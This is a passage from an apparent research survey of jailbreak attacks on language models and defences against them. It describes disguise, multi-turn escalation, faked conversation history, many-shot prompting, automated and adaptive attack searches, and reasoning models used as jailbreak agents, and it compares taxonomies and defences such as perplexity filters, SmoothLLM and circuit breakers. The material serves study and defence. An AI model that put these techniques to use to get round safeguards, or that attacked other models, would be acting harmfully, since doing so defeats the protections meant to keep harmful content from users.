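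The benchmark has 7,047 items, and Galisai and colleagues used it to test 31 models. Each attack was a single message, not tailored to any particular model. Three open-weight models judged by majority vote whether each answer was unsafe, and people reviewed the uncertain cases.

The original requests obtained harmful answers 3.84% of the time. For the rewritten requests the rate was 55.14%, ranging from 36.83% for the memoir to 64.68% for scholastic theology. The paper's abstract gives the overall rate as 55.75%. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate on rewritten requests, 16.73%, while OpenAI's were around 42% and those of several other developers above 65%. The models did no better on the most dangerous subjects, giving harmful answers to 57.47% of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests and 56.46% of cyberattack requests.

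Galisai and colleagues conclude that refusals depend too much on familiar wording. The large gap supports this, but the rewritten prompts also gave the model an analytical task that competed with refusing, and the benchmark does not separate the effects of the two changes. The judges looked for instructions or advice that could enable harm but did not test whether they would work.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a smaller comparison, had broadly similar results. It tested five families of attack on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Disguise attacks had the highest overall success rate and worked at least some of the time on every model. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, although all seven were much smaller than leading commercial models.

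An attack that disguises a harmful request in fluent text is easiest to detect in the model's answer, which the attacker usually wants in readable form. A classifier that checks answers may therefore catch the attack, unless the attacker also gets the model to disguise its answer.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

In gradual escalation, an attacker starts with harmless messages and moves towards the harmful request, making each message only slightly worse than something the model has already answered. No single message need look dangerous. Refusal training tends to miss this because its examples are mostly short, single exchanges, as Xu and colleagues point out. Their conversation attack was among the few that still worked often on the more resistant models, succeeding 53% of the time on o1-mini and 35.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

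The problem continued in later models. The networking company Cisco tested 15 proprietary models with 2,006 single prompts each and ran 1,456 conversations in total. Single prompts succeeded 2.19% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% on GPT-5.4, while conversations succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time. Some of the increase probably comes from the extra attempts a conversation allows rather than from escalation. This makes little difference to defenders, since real attackers can also keep talking.

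Settings also made a large difference. In the same test, conversation attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 44.83 percentage points less often with reasoning on than with it off. Someone using that model through another company's product could not tell whether reasoning was on.

An attacker with API access may be able to make up the model's earlier replies, because software that uses an API often sends the previous messages along with each new one. If the fake replies show the model cooperating, its training to continue a conversation consistently works against its training to refuse. A developer that keeps records can check the history for replies it never sent. It can also have a classifier judge the latest request and answer without relying on the history.

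Long prompts created a related weakness. Models can learn a new pattern from examples in the prompt without retraining, and developers encourage this because it makes models easier to adapt. In 2024 research that Jordan cites, putting hundreds of examples of harmful compliance in one prompt made a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. Refusal training built around short exchanges does little to counter so many examples. These prompts are easy to spot, however, because they are extremely long and repeat the same structure.

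Earlier messages can also strengthen a refusal. Jordan cites a study of multilingual red-teaming in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first response was a refusal. Part of the drop may be due to the requests themselves, since those a model refuses at once are probably ones it would resist anyway. But separate experiments lowered attack success by inserting examples of refusal into the prompt, which suggests that earlier refusals cause at least some of the drop.

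Defenders responded by checking whole conversations. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector has to take the history into account, because a score for one message can't reveal an intention spread over many. But rereading a long conversation after every message takes a lot of computing. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) built a detector that first condenses each message and then analyses how the messages relate, returning to the details only when necessary.

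This detector reached an F1 score of 0.94 out of 1 on 14,038 conversations. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative in the test, scored 0.07 lower and wrongly flagged harmless conversations at twice the rate. The test used a fixed set of conversations, so it doesn't show how well the detector would perform if attackers learned how it worked.

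### Automated search

Attackers can use software to search for jailbreaks instead of writing them themselves. *Jailbreaking LLMs*, a survey of research from 2022 to 2025, reports that advanced automated attacks routinely achieved success rates of 90% to 99% on open-weight models, while attacks without access to the model's internals reached 80% to 94% on proprietary ones. Xu and colleagues' results show that success rates had become uneven by 2025, with some automated attacks almost never working on the best-defended models.

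The method that drew most attention in 2023 uses a model's internal signals, such as gradients or the probabilities of possible words. Software changes a prompt slightly, checks whether a harmful answer has become more likely, and repeats. The method exploits the fact that refusal training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. If an answer starts cooperatively, the rest is likely to be cooperative too, because the model tends to continue text consistently. Attackers without access to a proprietary model's internals can run the search on an open-weight model and hope that the resulting prompt also works on the proprietary one.

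The resulting text often includes strings that mean nothing to a person. A perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, can catch it easily. Later versions of the method produced more natural text. In Xu and colleagues' tests, an attack of this kind succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on o1-mini, but it still succeeded 95% of the time on Qwen3-235B.

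An attacker can instead have another language model search for a working prompt. It proposes a prompt, reads the target's answer and tries again. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* reports that an early version from 2023 needed only about twenty attempts. The method exploits the same weaknesses as a human attacker's persuasion or disguise, but refusal training has to handle a new variation each time. The prompts are fluent, so a perplexity filter does little to catch them. The attack does leave a trace in the sequence of attempts, because one account keeps returning to the same forbidden subject from different angles.

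In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) let four reasoning models plan and conduct whole conversations with nine target models. For 97.14% of the 70 test requests, at least one combination of attacker and target produced the most harmful category of answer. Rates for individual targets were lower, at 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 90% for DeepSeek-V3.

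The attacking models flattered the target or built rapport in about 85% of cases and claimed an educational or research purpose in about 69%, so a monitor could have looked for these patterns. As a simple countermeasure, Hagendorff and colleagues also tried adding a fixed instruction to each incoming message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful. In a test with one attacker and ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages then led to the most harmful kind of answer. They didn't test how many harmless conversations the instruction would disrupt.

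Mass resampling is the crudest method. Software makes small random changes to a request and resends it until one version succeeds. This works because a model's refusals vary from one attempt to the next and depend on superficial features of the text. Training can make failures rarer, but eliminating them for every variation is difficult. The method succeeded 42.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These rates depend on how many attempts the tester allows, so they are not upper limits.

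Resampling produces many nearly identical requests, often with odd spacing or spelling. Limiting how fast each account can send requests slows the attack, unless the attacker spreads it over several accounts.

### Images and audio

Models that accept images or sound give attackers another way to present a request. The harmful part may be text inside a picture, or a harmless-looking sentence may become harmful only when combined with an image. An attacker can also alter an image in ways that people don't notice but that change how the model processes it. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attacker can adjust the text and the image together, which makes the attack harder to see and the defence more complicated. The paper also describes audio attacks that use simulated emotion.

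Refusal training may not carry over to these inputs because it has relied heavily on text. Ford and colleagues tested each scenario both as text alone and with an image, which allows a rough check. In English, text attacks succeeded 30.1% of the time on GPT-4o and 17.7% on its successor, GPT-5, while the success rate with images rose from 8.4% to 18.6%. Claude showed a similar but smaller pattern. OpenAI's progress on text evidently did not extend to images, at least on these scenarios.

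Even so, across all four models and both languages, attacks with images succeeded 24.4% of the time and text attacks 26%. The results depended heavily on the model, and Pixtral Large was clearly more vulnerable to text.

The traces an attack leaves depend on where the harmful content is. Software can extract written words from an image and pass them to an ordinary text classifier. If the harmful meaning comes from the combination of image and text, the classifier has to examine both together. An altered image may look normal to a human reviewer. OpenAI now tests its models on prohibited combinations of text and images, and reported that the GPT-5.6 models performed about as well as their predecessors.

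### Adaptive attacks and the effect of automation

Many of the results above come from static attacks. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, for example, sends every model the same prompts, regardless of the model's defences. An adaptive attacker who finds that a filter blocks unusual characters might switch to fluent prose. Each blocked attempt gives the attacker information, but *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that the typical defence learns nothing from the attacks it stops or misses.

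Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates close to zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap in a study of prompt injection alone. On one small open-weight model, the success rate of the strongest attack against each defence averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

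A low attack success rate on a static test therefore doesn't establish that a model resists other attacks. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 33.07% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.73% on a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Yet Meincke and colleagues found that ordinary persuasion still affected Gemini 3 Flash. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that newer models refuse plain harmful requests more reliably without necessarily resisting jailbreaks.

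Adapting an attack used to take a skilled and patient person, like the users who spent months refining their prompts in 2023. When Xu and colleagues had one model refine prompts for another, an attack on a small Llama model took less than two minutes on average and used about 74,000 tokens. Someone with no special skill at jailbreaking can leave a program like this running, or aim it at a new defence as soon as a developer introduces one.

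Automated jailbreaking still requires skill, but the attacking model can now supply much of it. When Hagendorff and colleagues replaced their reasoning models with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, only four of 900 responses reached the highest level of harm. One of the reasoning models, Qwen3-235B, was also a poor attacker because it kept revealing its strategy to the target. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue once it recognised that it had jailbroken another model. Developers could train models to refuse more consistently to attack other models, but someone running an open-weight model can undo that training.

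Defenders can automate the search too. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 AI chip to look for universal jailbreaks, and it planned to continue the search after release. It also tests its models against attackers that adapt and escalate during a conversation, with the additional safeguards turned off. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 on these tests.

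According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. OpenAI checks that old jailbreaks no longer work on Astra and runs new automated attacks against it.

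## How surveys classify attacks, and where they disagree

Some surveys sort jailbreaks by technique, such as personas, persuasion or disguise. Others sort them by what the attacker can see, how they produce the prompt, or which weakness in the model the prompt exploits. The choice has practical effects because developers need a list of attack types to check whether a test covers them all.

### By the attacker's access

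*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) credits a 2024 survey by Yi and colleagues with the common division of attacks into white-box and black-box. Mao and colleagues also sort attacks by the attacker's permissions, and by the attack's impact. Hong and colleagues built a much more detailed scheme from 272 papers on attacks, defences, benchmarks and datasets, a collection they last updated in May 2026. They divide black-box attacks into five groups: changing the prompt, searching for a better one by trial and error, using other language models to write it, spreading the request over several turns, and exploiting known weaknesses in the model. White-box attackers either alter the model or use its internal signals to improve a prompt.

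Classifying attacks by the access they require helps a developer see who could carry them out. A company can make white-box attacks much harder by keeping its model's parameters secret. But papers differ on how to classify prompts prepared on one model and used against another. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* calls these attacks "white-box transferable", although it assumes an attacker who can't see inside the target. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González and colleagues put attacks that use a stand-in model in the same group as black-box attacks.

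The surveys also disagree about what a jailbreak is. Hong and colleagues include retraining a model, editing its parameters and planting hidden triggers in it. Xu and colleagues rule out both retraining and "pre-filling", in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. If a jailbreak is a way of prompting, retraining doesn't count and pre-filling is a borderline case.

### By how the attack works

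Xu and colleagues sorted 34 published attacks into seven types, mostly by how the attacker produces the prompt. Attackers can follow a model's internal signals, make small edits to the text, have another language model write the prompt, use a manipulative strategy that people designed, or start from complete prompts and vary them. The other two types are conversations over several turns and attacks on specific flaws, such as poor handling of certain languages. The types based on internal signals, other language models and human-designed strategies account for 23 of the 34 attacks.

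These types overlap because some describe who writes the prompt, others the form of the conversation, and others the flaw the attack exploits. An attack in which one model holds a long conversation with another in a rare language would fit three of them. Xu and colleagues therefore label each attack only by its dominant mechanism, which makes it easier to pick representative attacks for a benchmark.

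*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) classifies attacks by how the text manipulates the model, and gives each conversation every label that applies. Its categories combine earlier classifications, refined using a red-teaming exercise at Sapienza University of Rome. In two-hour sessions, 48 participants from a master's course attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Their tasks ranged from eliciting biased statements to making the model reveal a hidden word, and they succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations.

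| Family | What it covers | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Roles, stories, supposedly harmless settings | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Instructions that compete with refusing | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracting or very complex tasks | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | False authority, emotion, urgency | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Misleading examples or premises, gradual escalation | 198 | 17.2% |
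| Encoding and obfuscation | Altered spelling, ciphers, rare languages | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims of special access | 100 | 11.0% |

"Data poisoning" usually means corrupting a model's training data, but here it means corrupting the conversation.

The table can't show which family works best, because most conversations combined several techniques. The successes recorded for the seven families add up to 311, although only 185 conversations succeeded. A conversation that used a persona may have succeeded because of something else in the prompt. The participants also attacked a small model, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well these techniques work on leading commercial models.

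One of the main disagreements between the schemes is whether a prompt can have more than one label. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, require exactly one category for each prompt. They developed their scheme for MLCommons, the industry group behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, and want different organisations to give a prompt the same label so that auditors can check the results. To keep the tests controlled and repeatable, they exclude multi-turn conversations, attacks in other languages, and attacks that rely mainly on social engineering.

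Hong and colleagues prefer several labels because a single one hides combinations. The best evidence for their view is in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (Zhou, Sun and Meng, 2026), which assigned 43 attack methods to four weaknesses and allowed more than one label per method. By a count of those labels, 31 of the 43 exploit at least two. *JailBound* (2026) instead gives combined attacks a category of their own, which keeps one label per attack but doesn't record what the attacker combined.

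*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) argues that existing schemes mostly describe an attack's form or method rather than the attacker's aim, so it sorts prompts by the kind of cyberattack they request, such as phishing. Giarrusso and colleagues criticise schemes based on harm. In a gradual conversation, the harmful aim may appear only near the end, so a label for the harm does little to help a detector recognise the earlier steps. Maple and colleagues treat harm and method as separate dimensions, so a prompt can have a label for each. This seems better, since an attacker can use the same persona to ask for a phishing email or a poison.

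### By the weakness in the model

Peláez-González and colleagues extended the two explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, adding a third weakness and a category for mixtures. Some papers still use only the original two, including *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

They define the weaknesses by what safety training covers. Mismatched generalisation means safety training has no examples of a kind of request the model understands. The new category, lack of robustness, means it has too few examples, so a small change in the prompt can change the response. Competing objectives keeps its earlier meaning. Mixed attacks use techniques from at least two of these groups.

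Surveys classify attacks to match them with remedies. For example, Peláez-González and colleagues divide mismatched generalisation into unusual inputs and interference with the output. A developer can screen an unusual input before the model reads it, or check the answer afterwards. Screening the prompt does little against someone who can edit the answer while the model is writing it, so the researchers advise developers not to let customers do this. That remedy isn't available for open-weight models.

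This scheme is hard for outsiders to apply to commercial models. Distinguishing between no safety examples and too few requires access to training data that developers mostly keep private, so an outsider who sees a disguised request succeed usually can't tell which explanation is right.

Zhou and colleagues also classify attacks by weakness, although their title refers to "attack surfaces". They independently labelled 43 methods found in 36 papers from 2023 to 2025, then resolved their disagreements. Two of the four weaknesses come from training: gaps in the training data, and learned patterns of human behaviour, such as deference to authority. The other two appear while the model generates an answer. Long or distracting text can draw the model's attention away from the harmful part of a request, and the model tends to continue in whatever direction its answer begins.

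Zhou and colleagues also recorded four features of each attack: how it queries the target, whether the text reads naturally, whether it depends on open or closed models, and what other language models contribute. Attacks that search for an exploitable behaviour pattern tended to refine their prompts over repeated queries (correlation 0.57). This suggests defenders worried about this weakness should watch for repeated attempts. But researchers often build on each other's methods, so the 43 attacks are not independent, and Zhou and colleagues present their correlations only as tendencies in published research.

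Different classification schemes can attribute the same attack to different causes. Giarrusso and colleagues classify prompts that include hundreds of examples of harmful compliance as data poisoning, while Peláez-González and colleagues put them under competing objectives. Zhou and colleagues list three weaknesses: data gaps, learned behaviour and limited attention. A developer who blames limited attention might split long prompts into sections and check each one, while one who blames competing objectives might change how the model ranks its goals. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to measure how much each weakness contributes to an attack's success, so these labels are hypotheses about causes.

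### FAR.AI's building blocks

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, classifies the parts of an attack instead of the whole. Its July report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), lists 67 techniques in four groups. The 23 core strategies contain the harmful request, for example inside a story, and can work on their own. The 21 augmentations, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, strengthen an attack but don't contain the request. The 17 transformations change the form of the content, for example by encoding it or turning text into an image. The 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer.

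The techniques come from published research, code repositories, online communities and FAR.AI's own work. Timm and colleagues usually kept the method but wrote new prompts, because they expected developers to have patched widely shared prompts. They left out adaptive attacks, which take far more resources to run.

To build a test prompt, FAR.AI takes one core strategy, any selection of augmentations and at most one transformation. Each augmentation can be present or absent, which gives 2^21 possible selections. There are 18 options for the transformation, including none. The number of combinations is therefore

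23 × 2^21 × 18 = 868,220,928

or about 870 million before removing invalid ones. This total is a calculation from FAR.AI's counts, not a figure it published; its own estimate is more than 100 million valid variants. An optional follow-up would multiply the 870 million by seven, to about 6 billion.

No list of named attacks can keep up with the number of possible attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 200 attacks across research repositories and points out that a benchmark with a fixed set misses any attack published after its release. A new attack adds one entry to such a list, whereas in FAR.AI's scheme a new core strategy adds about 38 million combinations and a new augmentation doubles the total.

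A tester can try only a small fraction of the 870 million combinations, but most of them aren't separate threats. Many differ only in a detail that doesn't affect the model, and Timm and colleagues found that some techniques made attacks less successful.

### One attack in six schemes

Suppose an attacker combines a persona, a disguise and an invented conversation in one request to a hosted chatbot. The placements in the table are inferred from each scheme's definitions, since the surveys don't discuss this attack.

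| Scheme | Persona | Disguise | Invented conversation | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Weakness for role-play | Obfuscation | Learning from examples in the prompt | Black-box, with several labels |
| Xu and colleagues | Human-designed strategy | Specific flaw | No clear match | One label, probably human-designed strategy |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Impersonation | Encoding and obfuscation | Data poisoning or goal conflict | Several families |
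| Peláez-González and colleagues | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalisation | Competing objectives | Mixed attack |
| Zhou and colleagues | Learned behaviour | Gap in training data | Learned behaviour and limited attention | Several weaknesses |
| Timm and colleagues | Augmentation | Transformation | Augmentation | Incomplete without a core strategy |

The schemes largely agree about the disguise and disagree most about the invented conversation. Xu and colleagues have a type for conversations over several turns, but the invented conversation may not fit it because those turns never took place. Under Giarrusso and colleagues' definitions, it is data poisoning if it supplies examples of compliance, and goal conflict if it works because the model stays consistent with its supposed history. It could easily do both, so both labels could apply.

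Xu and colleagues' scheme gives each attack a single label, so whoever classifies an attack must judge which part of it matters most. Someone who thought the attack worked mainly because of its disguise would file it under specific flaws. The label "mixed attack" avoids that judgement, but a developer would need labels for the separate parts to know what to fix.

In FAR.AI's scheme, the classification depends instead on which part of the attack contains the harmful request. If the attacker puts the request inside a role-play, the persona becomes part of a core strategy. Otherwise the description of the attack is incomplete. FAR.AI also records where in the input each technique acts, which for the invented conversation is the message history. This may be the most useful label for a defender, because it shows where to check regardless of why the technique works.

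### Testing, training and detection

Classifying attacks is most clearly useful for planning tests. Maple and colleagues point out that well-known styles such as role-play dominate informal collections of attacks, so a model's score may depend on the mix. Suppose role-play succeeds 5% of the time on a model and ciphers succeed 50% of the time. A test with nine role-play prompts for every cipher would give an attack success rate of 9.5%, while an even mix would give 27.5%. If a developer switched from the even mix to the one with mostly role-play, the model would appear much safer even though it hadn't changed. Reporting each category separately avoids this mistake.

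Category averages are less reliable for deciding which kind of attack is strongest. Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks on 11 models and found that one category's advantage over another could reverse when they left out a single method. Results also depend on the AI judge that scores the answers. Maple and colleagues held back comparative results because they had not yet analysed how reliably their judges scored each kind of attack. MLCommons therefore stressed that it was publishing a method, not a benchmark.

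A test with one prompt from each category can still miss attacks that combine techniques. Nobody can run 870 million prompts, but a tester could cover every pair of techniques. FAR.AI's building blocks allow only about 1,800 pairs if each attack uses at most one core strategy, one transformation and one follow-up. Testing pairs would still miss attacks that need three techniques together.

A classification can also help developers balance the training data for safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues collected 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, and Timm and colleagues suggest that combining techniques automatically could supply millions of prompts for developing safeguards. But technique labels don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because harmless requests can also involve a novelist's personas or a programmer's encodings. A classifier that learned to block the techniques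 would block many harmless requests. Hong and colleagues' collection therefore also includes 1,094,122 harmless prompts, which developers could use to train classifiers to tell the two apart.

Giarrusso and colleagues considered their dataset too small to train a detector, so they tested whether a description of the taxonomy would help an existing model detect jailbreaks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded, and asked whether the user was attempting one. They had removed the attacks on hidden words and system instructions because malicious intent in those cases was a matter of opinion.

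GPT-5 detected 65.9% of the attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. It caught 58 conversations both times and missed 18 both times. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 that it had missed without it, and missed 2 that it had caught. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time. Detection improved most for attempts to make the model state falsehoods, and barely improved for requests for help with non-physical harm.

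In a second test, GPT-5 had to name the techniques, and this time it also saw all of the model's replies except the last. With the taxonomy, it found an average of 26% of the correct families, compared with 22% without it, and 20% of the more specific techniques, compared with 14%. GPT-5 was evidently much better at detecting attacks than at identifying the techniques they used.

The detection test contained no harmless conversations, so a judge that labelled everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may have helped GPT-5 recognise attacks, or it may only have made it more likely to label any conversation a jailbreak. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that a missed attack is worse than a false alarm, which is reasonable for a judge that passes conversations to a human reviewer. For a service that blocks requests automatically, the value of the extra 13 detections would depend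 on the false refusal rate.

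## The first defences and why most failed, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers proposed many ways to stop jailbreaks, and most worked very well in the papers that introduced them. Xu and colleagues sort these defences by where they act. A developer can screen the prompt, add safety instructions to the system prompt, retrain the model, intervene while it generates an answer, or check the answer afterwards. Retraining is expensive and the developer has to repeat it for each model, but it adds little to the cost of running the model. Defences that avoid retraining often add computation to every request, including harmless ones.

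### Training on known attacks

The most obvious defence is to collect jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried a simple version of this on LLaMA-7B, a small open-weight model. They paired harmful prompts written by human red-teamers with refusals and mixed the pairs into the ordinary training data. Then they attacked the model with strings of text found by automated search.

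The attack succeeded 96% of the time with or without the extra training. Giving the training instead to a model that could already follow instructions lowered the rate from 96% to 95%. The success rate of harmful requests with no attack added fell from 95% to 89%, so the model had learned to refuse slightly more often but not to resist the attack. A harsher version of the training, which also penalised harmful answers, made the model repeat words such as "cannot" and left it unusable.

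Jain and colleagues did not train on the machine-made strings, because finding one could take hours on several graphics chips. Other researchers did train a version of the Mistral-7B model against this kind of search, and *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the standard chat version. The search succeeded 7.8% of the time on the specially trained model and 88.7% on the standard one. Hand-written jailbreaks, which the training had not targeted, succeeded 14.2% of the time instead of 77.4%. But an attack that uses another language model to write fluent prompts still succeeded 68.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% on the standard model. The specially trained model also scored lower on a test of conversation quality, 6.0 out of 10 compared with 7.6. The comparison is rough because the two models differed in other training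 too, but the protection evidently carried over to some new attacks much better than to others.

### Ranking instructions by source

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that many attacks work because models give the same priority to all the text they receive. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize the system prompt over the user's messages, and the user's messages over text from web pages or tools.

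The researchers trained the model on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it could not proceed that way.

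Wallace and colleagues reported that defence against system prompt extraction improved by 63%, and robustness to jailbreaks by more than 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The training also caused some additional false refusals, which they expected to fix with more data.

This method suits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. A jailbreak often contradicts no earlier instruction, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, so the model may have no conflicting instructions to rank. The model also has to recognise where an instruction came from, and an attacker can try to imitate a more trusted source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five levels and treats violations of the highest-ranked instructions as the most serious.

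### Filtering and rewriting the prompt

A perplexity filter, which catches the gibberish that automated searches tended to produce in 2023, averages the improbability of a text over its *n* tokens:

log perplexity = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

The filter blocks any prompt whose score exceeds a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to let through every plain harmful request in a benchmark, so that the filter would react only to the strange text. It caught practically every attack on the five small models they tested. It also flagged 6.3% of harmless instructions, and a stricter version that checked ten tokens at a time flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high to block every flagged prompt, but suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

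Jain and colleagues also tried to evade the perplexity filter by making the search for attack prompts favour natural text. The resulting prompts nearly always passed the simple version of the filter, but only about 20% passed the stricter one, and the attack then worked hardly better than an undisguised request. They warned that this apparent success for defenders might reflect the weakness of the search software available at the time. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) later reported an adaptive attack that got past a perplexity filter protecting a model with strong safety training.

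In another defence, a second model rewrites the prompt before it reaches the main model. The rewrite is meant to keep the request but remove the attack. Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT to do the rewriting.

| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, prompt rewritten | Plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

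Rewriting removed nearly all of the attack's effect on the first two models. It did little for Alpaca, which rarely refused harmful requests even without the attack. The method therefore depends on the model's refusal training, although ChatGPT sometimes helped by refusing to rewrite a harmful prompt. Rewriting lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 10% to 15%. Jain and colleagues also showed that an attacker with access to the rewriting model's parameters could make it reproduce the attack string exactly.

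A milder method keeps the wording but splits words into unusual pieces before the model processes them. On Vicuna, this lowered the attack's success rate from 79% to 52% but raised the rate for plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. The model was apparently worse at refusing requests in a form its safety training had not covered, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation.

### Altering copies of the prompt and taking a vote

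Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing about 10% of the characters in a machine-made attack string could cut its success rate to below 1%. Their defence makes several copies of each incoming prompt and randomly changes some characters in each copy. The model answers every copy, and a separate check labels each answer harmful or harmless. The system then returns a random answer from the larger group.

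The best-known automated search for jailbreaks succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. It was less effective against fluent prompts written by another language model. It cut their success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

The value of voting depends on how often the attack survives the changes. If each altered copy has a chance *s* of producing a harmful answer, an attack on nine copies wins the vote when at least five do:

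P(attack succeeds) = Σ C(9, *k*) × *s*^*k* × (1 − *s*)^(9 − *k*), for *k* from 5 to 9

Here C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of nine. An attack that survives alteration in 30% of copies succeeds about 10% of the time. If an attacker adapts it to survive in 70% of copies, it succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 70% against a single altered copy. Adding copies helps whichever side already has the advantage, so with 21 copies the 10% success rate falls to under 3% and the 90% rate rises to over 97%.

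This calculation assumes that each copy has the same, independent chance of success, which is reasonable when the copies are random changes to one prompt. If the 30% is instead an average over prompts that always survive the changes and prompts that never do, voting has no effect on the result.

Robey and colleagues used the same kind of formula to derive a guarantee for SmoothLLM. They assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change, and they called this assumption a simplification. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic guarantee instead.

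A system with ten copies needs ten times as many model runs. Robey and colleagues point out that the attacker needs far more, about 256,000 queries to find one string. But the defender has to run the extra copies for every request. At a million requests a day, ten copies would mean nine million extra runs. Altering characters also makes ordinary prompts harder to read. With 5% of characters altered and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) tries to reduce this loss by voting over rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning.

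Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. But the adaptive attack was also an automated search for a string, built on an approximation of the defence, so the test doesn't show how SmoothLLM would perform against a fluent prompt written to still work despite spelling mistakes.

### Changing or reading the model's internal activations

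Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in June 2024, act on the model's activations instead of the text. The reasoning is that attackers can phrase a request in many ways, but the model has to pass through similar internal states to produce the harmful answer. If training disrupts those states, the form of the attack should not matter.

The training uses one set of harmful texts and another of ordinary conversations. For the harmful texts, it reduces the cosine similarity between the model's activations and those of an unmodified copy. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the ordinary conversations, it keeps the model's activations close to the copy's. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful texts and ends with the two aims weighted equally. If a jailbreak gets past the model's initial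 refusal, the answer should then break down into nonsense or a refusal.

On the open-weight Llama-3-8B, the average success rate over ten conditions, nine of them attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's conversation score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00, and the method requires no extra computation when the model is in use. At least in the original paper, this was a far better trade-off than training on known attacks.

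A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate after a few changes to one of the attacks Zou and colleagues had used. That attack alters the numbers a model converts its input into, which a customer of a hosted chatbot cannot do. Schwinn accepted that the finding might not carry over to ordinary prompts, but it showed that the original test had underestimated a determined attacker.

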